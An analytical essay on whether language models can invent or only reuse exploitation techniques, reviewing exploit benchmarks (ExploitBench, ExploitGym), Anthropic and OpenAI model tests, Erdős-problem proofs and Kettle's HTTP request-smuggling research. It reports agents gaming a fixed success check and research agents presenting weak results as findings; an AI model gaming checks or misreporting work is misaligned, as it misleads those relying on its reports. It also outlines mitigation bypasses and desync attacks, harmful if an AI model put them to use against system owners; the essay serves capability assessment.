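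Researchers can partly automate testing how general a technique is if they have enough targets to try it on. Jattke and colleagues had 40 memory modules to test on. Yun and colleagues took 56 attack programs that ArcHeap had generated for the 2012 version of Ubuntu, a form of Linux, and ran them on later versions. Forty-nine still worked on the 2014 and 2016 versions, and 45 worked on the 2018 version.

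These tests show where a particular attack works, but not whether the agent understands the idea behind it, as Shacham did when he generalised earlier tricks for reusing code. An agent might have ten verified exploits and still not notice that they share a method that would work on a hundred other products.

Judging whether an unfinished idea is worth pursuing is harder still. If the verifier only reports complete success, an attack that is one step short gets the same result as a hopeless one. Yun and colleagues avoided this problem by checking for primitives, because they considered building complete attacks automatically extremely difficult and inefficient. Their solution depended on people already knowing which primitives are useful. ArcHeap also ignores changes inside the heap itself, because it can't easily tell damage from the allocator's normal work. It would therefore miss a new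 technique whose only effect appeared there.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has an even better verifier than the ones in exploitation, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. If a model proves something nobody had proved before, it cannot have copied the proof from its training data.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, used Lean to test models on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of these problems, chose 68 for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

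Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, as of September 1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 problems and four other models had solved none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. The test may understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem. Its written proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

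Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. It solved each in only some of its attempts, such as one out of three, as one would expect if success depended partly on the number of attempts. Another 172 attempts at other problems all failed, and the whole effort cost over $220,000. Extra attempts helped with problems that Astra could barely solve but not with most of the others, at least at these budgets.

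Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The benchmark's official score was therefore soon out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats AI's earlier successes in research mathematics as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions. The successes support that conclusion, and they rule out the strongest version of the argument from training data, that a model can produce only results people have already published. They don't show that the models invented new methods, because a model can settle an open question by applying a known method in the right place, much as an attacker can use return-oriented programming, a known technique,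 to break into a new target. Epoch AI said in September that mathematicians still had to study Astra's solutions to see what kind of ideas they contained.

Even a perfect proof checker can't establish whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found solutions in papers that Bloom, who maintains a public list of the problems, did not know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". SiliconANGLE adds that even when a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the answer matters. Exploitation has no public list of unsolved problems as thorough as Bloom's, so similar mistakes would be harder to catch.

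### Research without a verifier

Erdős had also done part of the work by asking the questions, and Bloom did more of it by choosing which were worth answering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on projects that include more of those choices. They gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and web access. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

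The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six overall. A lack of initial ideas does not seem to have been the main problem, since the agents proposed directions very close to the ones the human authors had taken, and one paper scored three out of four for originality. But the agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings.

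Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out problems that the human authors would later raise, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half their model budget unused. Using the rest might not have helped much, since they had no good way to decide what to try next.

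The study included only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have since appeared.

Shehada and Qian used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to attack Android, where it had an automatic test of success and produced working exploits. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the contrast fits the view that such a test makes up for some of what a model lacks in judgement.

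### What carries over to exploitation

Finding a generic bypass for a mitigation is more like settling an Erdős problem than writing an AI research paper, because the problem is already well defined. Defenders pose it when they deploy the mitigation, and they have often published what it should prevent. An attacker can run a copy of the protected software, let an agent try to break it, and check the result automatically. The evidence from ArcHeap, Blacksmith and mathematics suggests that this kind of search can succeed even if nobody has published the answer.

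A success rate on Erdős problems is weak evidence of the odds of beating a browser's defences, and ability in mathematics does not guarantee ability in software. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra set a record on its index of mathematical ability but scored lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

New classes of attack are harder to search for, even when a test can verify them. For example, a test could put a secret in one program and ask an agent running in another to report it. This test would have accepted Spectre in 2010, eight years before anyone disclosed it, because the test checks only the answer, not the method. But it would also have rejected every attempt until nearly all of the attack was in place. Without some reason to suspect the computations that the processor discards, nobody would have known where to search or whether to continue.

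In ArcHeap, Blacksmith and AutoCAT, people decided where to search. A language model might be able to take over some of that work, and its training on published text could help. Jattke and colleagues began by noticing an assumption that every published Rowhammer attack shared, and a model trained on all of those papers is well placed to identify it too. The model would then have to abandon the standard approach, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested rarely made changes of that kind.

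## How well do language models apply known techniques to hardened software?

Agents that rarely abandon a standard approach can still break into hardened software wherever that approach works. In 2026, several groups measured how often it works by giving models real flaws and checking whether the models could exploit them. The reasons for the failures matter as much as the number of successes. A model may fail because the target requires an unpublished technique, which would fit the argument for a ceiling, but it may also run out of time, give up too early or face a flaw that nobody could exploit.

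### A small interpreter with modern defences

In January 2026, Heelan's agents exploited a zero-day that another of his agents had found in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. No public exploit existed, so the agents had to work out how to use the vulnerability to read and change the interpreter's memory.

Heelan ran the agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and gave them six scenarios with different mitigations, goals and restrictions. One goal was to start a command shell, and one restriction was that the exploit could not rely on fixed memory positions. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits. Most scenarios took less than an hour. Heelan allowed each run 30 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. This limit was enough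 for every scenario except the hardest.

In the hardest task, the agent had to write specified text to a file. Heelan enabled address randomisation, non-executable memory, strict control-flow integrity and a shadow stack. He also added a sandbox that stopped the exploit from starting a shell, and removed the interpreter's own file-handling functions. Writing a file takes several function calls, and the shadow stack rules out return-oriented programming, the usual way of chaining them. GPT-5.2 instead chained seven calls through the clean-up routines that a program runs as it exits. Its run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or nearly $150 including the other agents Heelan ran at the same time. He could not find a written description of the approach, though he suspects that professionals know it.

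The exploits relied on known weaknesses and gaps in how protections were deployed, not on a new general way to defeat those protections, so the agents' work was ordinary by the standards of professional human exploit developers. But QuickJS lacks the extra defences that Google builds into Chrome's far more complex JavaScript engine. Heelan urged AI developers to test their models on hard targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, and to publish the results even if the models produced no exploits.

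### ExploitBench's ladder

Two benchmarks released in May 2026 used harder targets. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested nine models on 41 bugs that Google had already fixed in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. They left V8's usual mitigations on, including the V8 sandbox, which confines a web page's JavaScript objects to one region of memory so that a bug in V8 does not expose the rest of the program. The benchmark leaves out Chrome's separate sandbox around the whole program, so a full success is like taking control of one browser tab, not the whole computer.

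Each agent received V8's source code and the fix for the bug, but no ready-made exploit. Real attackers often start from the same position. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a fix shows attackers where the bug is.

Earlier benchmarks mostly recorded only pass or fail, and a pass often required only crashing the program. Lee and Brumley divided exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers to see where each model stopped. The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which a model reached each tier in at least one of three attempts.

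| Tier | What the agent must do | Capabilities | Claude Mythos Preview | Best publicly available model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run the code that the fix changed | 2 | 41 | 41 (several models) |
| 4 | Trigger the bug | 3 | 37 | 27 (GPT-5.5) |
| 3 | Build primitives inside the V8 sandbox | 4 | 35 | 16 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| 2 | Read, write or locate memory outside the V8 sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 (GPT-5.5) |
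| 1 | Redirect the processor, then run chosen code | 2 | 18 | 1 (GPT-5.5, which only redirected the processor) |

A program grades every capability, with no human or AI judge. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program stores a random number and checks whether the exploit returns it. It runs each submission three times with different memory layouts, and all three runs must succeed. Agents submitted 429 exploits with fixed addresses, and none earned credit.

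Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 bugs. It made three attempts at each bug, at an average cost of $204 per attempt, or about $1,400 per bug fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a bug like these.

All eight public models usually reached the right code, but four rarely built an exploitation primitive after triggering a bug. The other four, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each built primitives inside the V8 sandbox for 10 to 16 bugs but almost never escaped it. GPT-5.5 completed one exploit, but only when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding software.

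### Why the public models stalled

A lack of unpublished techniques does not explain why the public models failed, at least on most of the bugs that Mythos Preview exploited. People have published ways out of the V8 sandbox, and the public models' training data probably included some of them. Lee and Brumley observed agents recalling general methods of building primitives, much as a human researcher would, rather than reproducing whole exploits from memory. They can't rule out memorised exploits in every case, because write-ups exist for bugs like these and the random memory layouts only prevent agents from reusing copied addresses.

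Lee and Brumley conclude that the public models lacked reasoning ability and would not have done much better with a larger budget. Attempts were limited to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action. Mythos Preview succeeded within that limit, and the other models' failed attempts did not cluster at it, which supports the conclusion. Lee and Brumley also claim that each step up the ladder takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their figures don't show this. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically had its first primitives within 40 turns and full control after 110 to 200.

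A model whose attempt ends well before the limit may also have given up. Lee and Brumley tested this with a second set of runs in which their software prompted agents to continue if they stopped early or had not submitted anything for a while. GPT-5.5 then built primitives inside the V8 sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, so its first score had understated its ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and about three times as many of its attempts ended early because of technical errors. The prompts hardly helped any public model get out of the V8 sandbox. Lack of persistence therefore explains some of the failures at the easier stages, but lack of skill better explains those at the hardest stages.

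Mythos Preview's own failures are harder to interpret. It fully exploited 16 bugs in the runs with encouragement and 18 in the runs without it. Cheng and colleagues report 21 fully exploited bugs across both sets of runs, matching the public leaderboard. The model must therefore have exploited 13 bugs in both sets, five only without encouragement and three only with it. Chance evidently decided some of the results, so failing on a bug in three attempts is weak evidence that the bug required a new technique. In one case the model succeeded with a plan that Lee and another exploit developer had privately considered and rejected as too complex.

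The leaderboard also differs from the preprint on GPT-5.5. The May 15 preprint records one full success, and AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026) found two on the leaderboard three days later. Cheng and colleagues say both required OpenAI's own software. The second probably came from a run that Lee and Brumley added after finishing the preprint.

### ExploitGym with defences off and on

*ExploitGym* covers more kinds of software, with 520 tasks based on flaws in ordinary programs, 185 on flaws in V8 and 193 on flaws in the Linux kernel. Agents are given a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. They then have two hours to retrieve a secret they can reach only by running code with permissions they should not have. An AI judge checks whether they used the intended flaw.

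For the main runs, the researchers switched off standard defences, such as address randomisation and the V8 sandbox. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17 percent) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13 percent). The researchers then switched the defences on and ran each model again on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs, off → on | V8, off → on | Linux kernel, off → on | Total, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
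| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, including 71 percent of Mythos Preview's and 82 percent of GPT-5.5's. The researchers describe some of the exploits that got past the defences, and all of these used known methods. Some, for instance, got around address randomisation by overwriting only the part of an address that randomisation leaves unchanged. Others escaped the V8 sandbox using previously published methods.

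With the defences off, GPT-5.4 turned a V8 flaw into full control in 71 minutes, at a cost of $15.80, even though the flaw produced only a harmless error message in the version of V8 that users run. It could not do this once the defences were back on, because it did not know where the code it wanted to use was, and the V8 sandbox blocked its forged object. Mythos Preview overcame the same kinds of defence on 17 other V8 flaws, so GPT-5.4 may have failed only because it is less skilled.

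But a stronger model might have failed on that flaw too. Some flaws only let an attacker write to memory, so an attacker who also needs to read an address must find a second flaw or invent a technique that works without one. ExploitGym gives agents one flaw and two hours, so its results can't show how often a second flaw would have been enough.

Many of the other failures had ordinary causes:

- Time ran out on 36 percent of GPT-5.5's tasks and 24 percent of Mythos Preview's. When the researchers allowed six hours per task, with the defences still off, Mythos Preview reached 204 successes and was still finding more. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after half an hour, at about 15.
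- Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided early on that a flaw was not exploitable.
- GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and another model, GLM-5.1, refused 23, on safety grounds.
- Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Nobody has a working exploit for every task.

The two best models also differed in which tasks they failed. Mythos Preview failed on 29 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved, and GPT-5.5 failed on 66 that Mythos Preview solved. The models presumably learned from much the same published literature, so if the main obstacle were techniques missing from it, they should have failed on mostly the same tasks. Since one of the two models solved each of these 95 tasks, the other's failure is weak evidence of a limit on AI in general.

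The strict definition of success excludes some attacks that would have been just as useful to a real attacker. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but the judge rejected many of these attempts because they used a flaw other than the one supplied. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In a few cases it decided that the supplied flaw was useless and searched for a new one.

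With the V8 sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 44 percent of ExploitBench's bugs but only about 9 percent of ExploitGym's V8 bugs. The choice of bugs probably accounts for much of the gap. ExploitBench's bugs came from a list of V8 exploits, whereas many of ExploitGym's came from automated testing, which often finds shallow bugs of little use to an attacker. ExploitBench also counted the best of three attempts, while ExploitGym allowed only one.

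### Firefox, Linux and a virtual machine

Anthropic's tests of its own models show how quickly they improved at reusing known techniques. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the processor 29 more times.

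The test program imitated the part of Firefox that runs web pages, but without the browser's sandbox or other layers of defence, so this was not a test of hardened software. Both models worked with the same software flaws, though, so the improvement came from the model. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview combined well-understood techniques, including return-oriented programming, in new ways.

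Mythos Preview also did well against the Linux kernel when it started as an ordinary user on the machine. The researchers gave it a list of 100 kernel flaws, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts to take over the machine with these flaws succeeded. In a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs, so it was plainly reusing known work. The two exploits Anthropic describes in detail need a network permission that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users. One took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

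The model had more trouble attacking Linux over a network. It scanned the kernel several thousand times and found many flaws that a remote attacker could trigger, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences.

Mythos Preview exploited FreeBSD's kernel over a network without human help, but, as Calif's critic had pointed out, that kernel did not randomise its addresses. On Linux, it took over machines as a local user in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four vulnerabilities, typically using one to learn an address and another to write there. So it could defeat randomisation when it had both kinds of vulnerability. These successes suggest that it was missing a way to learn addresses or control how the kernel arranges its memory remotely, which is much harder because a remote attacker can only send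 messages and study the replies.

The remote attempts most likely failed because the model found ways to write to the kernel's memory but no way to read from it. Another vulnerability could have filled that gap, as one did locally, and so could a new technique that worked without knowing any addresses. Anthropic does not say which of these its researchers think was missing. Of the failures here, this one fits premise 2 best, because a hard barrier stopped a capable model despite thousands of attempts. But it does not show that only a new technique would have worked.

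Anthropic reported a similar failure with a virtual-machine monitor, the software that cloud companies use to keep customers apart when they share a computer. Its makers wrote it in a memory-safe language, but software that controls hardware has to bypass the language's protections in places. In one of those places, Mythos Preview found a flaw that let a program inside a virtual machine write to the host computer's memory. This was enough to crash the host's software, but the model could not build a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the flaw might be useful as part of a chain, so the model may again have lacked a second vulnerability. They did not name the product because its makers had not yet fixed the flaw.

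Other flaws are too weak to exploit easily. In FFmpeg, a popular video library, the model found a 16-year-old bug that lets an attacker write only a few bytes outside the intended memory. Anthropic thinks anyone would struggle to exploit it.

Carlini and colleagues also report a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser and operating system sandboxes. If that is right, a model had already used known techniques to defeat one of the hardest common targets by April 2026. But Anthropic withheld the details until the browser's makers could fix the flaws, and its staff helped make some of the model's other browser exploits more powerful.

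### Later models

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a model that performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing a third as many tokens. OpenAI gave each model five attempts per bug, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the preprint. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws and primitives but did not assemble a complete exploit chain by itself.

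By September, OpenAI had reported a perfect score on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI used the leaderboard's scoring method, Astra fully exploited all 41 bugs, including the 20 that Mythos Preview had failed to fully exploit in May. The score alone is not enough to tell whether Astra used any unpublished techniques.

Some of the improvement may have come from memory, because Astra's training data could have included these public bugs. OpenAI built another test from recently disclosed, serious vulnerabilities for this reason, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the test used vulnerabilities from the previous three months and Astra scored 39 percent.

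Memorisation probably doesn't explain all of the fall from 100 to 39 percent. ExploitBench's bugs came from a list of exploits, so people had already shown that many of them were exploitable, whereas some of the recent vulnerabilities may not be. During the newer test, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. It could not have copied those from its training data, although it may have exploited them with known methods.

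noze also gives Astra's score on ExploitGym as 42 percent, but this should not be set beside the 17 percent that Mythos Preview scored in the original study. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* quotes OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark as 26 percent, about twice what the original study found. OpenAI must have run the benchmark under different conditions.

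Evaluators got different results from Astra on the hardest targets. Campus Technology reports that in OpenAI tests led by experts, Astra found new vulnerabilities in a hardened browser, escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. GPT-5.6 Sol had not managed this by itself in June. The outside evaluator Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings may be correct. The experts in OpenAI's tests may have given Astra useful guidance, and the two organisations may define "hardened" differently.

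OpenAI nevertheless decided that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened, critical systems without human help. A model could meet that definition using only known exploitation techniques.

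## Can language models invent web attack techniques?

Exploit benchmarks can't show whether a model has invented anything, because known techniques can earn full marks. James Kettle, PortSwigger's director of research, tested invention directly. *Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes the HTTP Terminator, an automated system that uses language models to think up new attacks on websites and then tries them on live ones. Kettle expected people to dispute that its discoveries were original, so he used it on the subject he knew best, HTTP request smuggling (also known as HTTP desync), on which he had already spent four years.

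### How request smuggling works

On a typical photo-sharing site, visitors' browsers send requests to a front-end server, which forwards them to a back-end server that finds the photos. To save time, the front-end sends many people's requests one after another over a shared connection. HTTP/1.1, an old but still common version of the web's protocol, separates these requests only weakly, because each server has to use the requests themselves to work out where one ends and the next begins. For instance, a request may state its own length.

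An attacker can send a request whose length the two servers measure differently. The front-end treats it as a single request, but the back-end stops reading it earlier and treats the rest as the start of the next request. If the next request comes from another visitor, the attacker has changed that visitor's request.

A more damaging version, response queue poisoning, makes the back-end send one more response than the front-end expects. The front-end then matches responses to the wrong requests, so visitors receive pages meant for other people. The attacker also receives some of these pages, often with the credentials that keep the intended recipients logged in.

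Request smuggling dates from 2005, and Kettle revived it in 2019. In a press release, PortSwigger (2025) claimed that more than 22 million websites were still vulnerable to new variants. It blamed the protocol, whose weak boundaries between requests remain when servers are fixed one at a time. Attackers who can keep finding new variants therefore have many targets.

Kettle defined a novel result in this field as any of the following:

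- A new trigger, which is a feature of a request that makes the two servers disagree.
- A new pattern, such as writing one line of a request so that only the front-end notices it.
- A new class, meaning a different kind of disagreement. In one known class, the front-end thinks a request has no body while the back-end waits for one.
- A new way of turning a disagreement into harm, or of making an existing way work better.

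He considered a trigger more significant if it worked on several different servers, since otherwise it might be a bug in one product. He also treated every idea as a lead until it worked on a live website run by someone else, because a model can easily produce original requests that would achieve nothing in any realistic setup. This test is stricter than the lowest level of novelty, which counts any exploit for a new bug, but many triggers still fall well short of a new class of attack.

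### A technique the models could not have read

Kettle had also invented and used, but never published, a technique he calls the protocol ruler. It shows whether a front-end rewrites part of a request before forwarding it. Nearly all servers reject a request if one of its header lines, which carry information about the request, is too long. Rewriting usually changes the length, so a researcher can measure how much text fits before the back-end rejects the request and infer what the front-end changed.

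He asked the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time how to detect that a front-end was changing its input, and none of them suggested the ruler. He then narrowed the question to one kind of change and ruled out an easy method that often isn't available, which raised the success rate to 5 percent.

The success rate fell back to 0 when Kettle gave the models a hint, an older trick of his that he had adapted to create the ruler. That trick compares how long a server takes to respond to a valid name and to one slightly over the length limit. The models' answers focused on the timing and missed the idea of using a limit as a measuring device. Shortly before publishing, Kettle repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and the success rate with the hint was 30 percent.

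This is close to the test that the unnamed researcher in the Ptaceks' essay suggested, doubting whether models could arrive at techniques nobody had written down. Some models did, though Kettle knew the answer and could steer his questions towards it. He reports percentages without saying how often he asked, so the difference between 0 and 5 percent could be partly luck. The ruler is also a way of gathering information about a target, which is easier to think of than a way of breaking in. Even so, a 5 percent success rate is useful to someone who can ask repeatedly and test the answers.

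### From standards documents to vulnerable websites

Kettle modelled the HTTP Terminator's four stages on his own way of working. Ideation produces possible techniques, and evaluation tests which ones work. Weaponisation turns a working technique into a demonstration of real harm. In the last stage, the cascade, each discovery prompts further ideas.

Simply asking a model for new ideas failed. Kettle told one to write novel requests that would expose bugs in web servers, and he avoided the words "desync" and "smuggling" so that it would not fall back on published attacks. Very few of the results were new, and many looked copied from his own papers. The best were obscure enough that a newcomer to the field could mistake them for new ones. He concluded that running the same prompt 10,000 times would not produce 10,000 new ideas. Infosecurity Magazine's article contains much the same criticism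 of repeated runs of one model.

The underlying problem is that models anchor on whatever the prompt gives them, as they did on the timing in Kettle's hint. In its review *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026), PentesterLab, a company that trains security testers, calls this one of the most interesting findings because people usually expect more context to help.

Security researchers often look for ideas in RFCs, the public documents that define how internet protocols should behave. Kettle had the system split these into fragments of one to three sentences and give the model one fragment at a time, with instructions to base one to five candidate attacks on it. The fragments were too short to contain much irrelevant material, and they gave the model thousands of starting points. Anchoring then became an advantage, because a model focused on an obscure rule about encrypted connections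 is less likely to propose a famous attack instead.

The system extracted 15,000 fragments from 138 RFCs on web and email protocols, and the model used them to generate 30,000 candidates, not counting duplicates. RFCs are published, but they mostly describe how servers should behave, and only a few of their rules come close to pointing out a danger. A model that derives an attack from an RFC is therefore doing more than recombining published attack methods, which is all it could do if premise 3 were true.

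The evaluation stage tried the candidates on 30,000 websites whose owners had authorised testing through bug bounties or similar programmes. The system first sent an ordinary request that always got the same response. It then sent a candidate over a separate connection and checked whether the response to the ordinary request changed. A change meant that one request had interfered with another. Because the test did not depend on the form of the interference, it could detect kinds of desync that Kettle did not know existed.

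This left roughly 700 vulnerable targets. A single trigger accounted for more than 200 of them, so the total doesn't show how many techniques were invented. Another trigger was a less obvious version of a known trick that worked on quite a few sites, including one belonging to the US government. Kettle passed it to a collaborator, Paolo Arnolfo, who used it to reach an airport's internal pages showing flights, passengers and luggage.

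### Making the attacks work

The agents that had to demonstrate these flaws were surprisingly bad at it. Kettle writes that even the strongest models made beginners' mistakes, such as treating a normal feature of HTTP as a vulnerability, and that better instructions did not help. He therefore used fixed code that the agents could not edit to check whether an attack had succeeded. At first the agents found ways to pass the check without succeeding, for example by describing the victim's response in terms that also matched the attacker's own response. After he closed these loopholes, the system produced no false positives.

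So the models had trouble applying a well-documented attack even though they had proposed new triggers for it, which is the opposite of what one would expect from premise 3. But the comparison overstates their inventiveness, because the system could discard thousands of bad triggers with almost no effort, while one agent's mistaken claim of success could mislead everyone who relied on it.

The clearest invention came from this stage. Response queue poisoning often fails because the front-end detects the extra response and closes the connection. The only known remedy was to send a huge number of requests very quickly, which also often failed and could knock the site offline. Kettle had an agent propose 16 other remedies, and the system tested all of them on every target. The one that worked leaves the attacker's hidden request slightly incomplete, so the back-end doesn't send the second response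 until the victim's request arrives and completes it.

Kettle calls this the dangling-byte technique and found it extremely effective wherever the back-end was tolerant enough. On many sites it solved a problem that had troubled human attackers. But that problem was a side effect of how front-ends work, not a defence designed to stop the attack. In that respect the technique is more like the memory tricks that Shehada and Qian's agents found than a generic bypass of a mitigation. Kettle was surprised that the other 15 ideas failed but moved on before investigating, so their failure is hard to interpret.

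### Following up accidents

Kettle had always used one discovery to look for the next, but he says he greatly underestimated how much this mattered until he read the system's logs. Much of the process recorded in the logs was also accidental. In one case, a bug in the testing software garbled a candidate, and the garbled version made an investment website leak part of its memory. Kettle realised that the system was triggering all sorts of dangerous behaviour and ignoring anything that wasn't a desync.

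Kettle added a check for responses that mixed text with unreadable data. It soon flagged a site that answered one request with two responses, even though the servers did not disagree about the request's length. He regards this "response forking" as effectively a new class of desync, but he could not exploit it. He then adjusted the check to look for similar cases, which led him to a zero-day in Apache Traffic Server, software that passes requests between visitors and websites. That discovery also depended on the model failing to follow its instructions and on a lucky random change the system made to what the model had written. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

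A different bug, in Kettle's testing software, had been hiding some of the model's best work. While investigating an odd response from a Meta server, Kettle noticed that the server treated a request as empty if it stated its length twice, even when both lengths were correct. Arnolfo and another collaborator, Francesco Mariani, soon exploited the same behaviour on another organisation's login server. Kettle wondered why the HTTP Terminator had missed it and found that his software was breaking every request that stated its length twice.

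Once he had fixed the software, the system confirmed many triggers that the model had written months earlier. One worked on most of a bank's public systems, and the HTTP Terminator accidentally obtained one of the bank's long-lived access keys while preparing a demonstration. In this case the model had already produced the idea, but a fault in the verifier had kept anyone from noticing.

Kettle also tried to automate the cascade. He gave a model the evidence for each finding and asked what might explain the behaviour and whether that explanation had wider security consequences. The model made useful small connections but struggled with larger ones that he could see, even when he pressed it to think bigger. The new triggers this produced led to only a few minor findings. Two of the three broader ideas he describes remain unproven leads, and he considers the other among the most significant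 discoveries of the project.

### Shared-parser confusion

The third idea came from the trigger that exposed more than 200 websites. An RFC mentions a content label that gets special treatment in one kind of response, and the model proposed putting this label on a request instead. The model's own elaborate version failed on every target, but a simpler request with the same label worked on several kinds of server. Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to that line of the RFC, because it concerned responses and he had never seen this part of a request cause a desync.

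When the system later analysed one of these findings, it noted that the rule was meant for responses, and that a server using the same code to read requests and responses would wrongly apply the rule to requests. In some runs it also suggested more broadly that "any response-processing feature could be exploited by a request". This problem is shared-parser confusion (a parser is the code that reads a message and works out its parts). An attacker who can only send requests may therefore be able to reach code written to handle responses.

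Kettle recognised that this was important because it explained strange behaviour he had seen before, such as servers obeying an instruction to set a cookie in a request, although only a response should contain one. He validated the idea and searched for earlier work. By his account, neither he nor the system would have discovered it alone. The model made the general connection only in some runs, so someone also had to notice those runs.

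The nearest published work Kettle found was researcher Orange Tsai's *Confusion Attacks* (2024), which includes a chain that uses Apache's handling of a response to make the server send requests on an attacker's behalf. He says the overlap is only partial, because Tsai focused on Apache and did not turn the idea into a class of attack that works on completely different servers.

If that is accurate, the new step was a generalisation, much like Shacham's with return-oriented programming, though the model may have read Tsai's work in training. Kettle expects shared-parser confusion to produce many notable attacks over the coming years, but so far most of the evidence that it applies widely comes from the one trigger.

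### How much the system did alone

Kettle answers "Absolutely" when asked whether AI can do novel security research autonomously. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), his summary of the project, says just as firmly that fully autonomous research is real.

Other accounts put more emphasis on human involvement. WIRED headlined its report *The Most Dangerous AI Hacking Techniques Still Have Humans in the Loop*. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted HTTP Terminator* (2026) describes the cascade behind the Apache discovery as human-guided. In *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, on PortSwigger's own blog, Hughes (2026) writes that the strongest results came when Kettle got involved again. According to the podcast notes for Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026), the research was novel, but listeners shouldn't expect the same from a single prompt.

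The accounts largely agree about what happened, and Kettle himself says that most of the system's value depends on having an expert at the cascade stage. The accounts differ mainly in which discoveries they refer to.

| Discovery | The system's part | Kettle's part | Worked on live sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New triggers | Generated and confirmed them | Designed the search and the test | Yes |
| Dangling-byte technique | Proposed and tested it | Chose the problem | Yes |
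| Stating the length twice (new pattern) | Generated it months earlier, later used it against a bank | Noticed the behaviour and repaired the test | Yes |
| Response forking (possible new class) | Set it off | Added the check that caught it and worked out what it was | Seen once, not exploited |
| Shared-parser confusion | Suggested the general idea in some runs | Recognised and validated it | Yes, mainly through one trigger |

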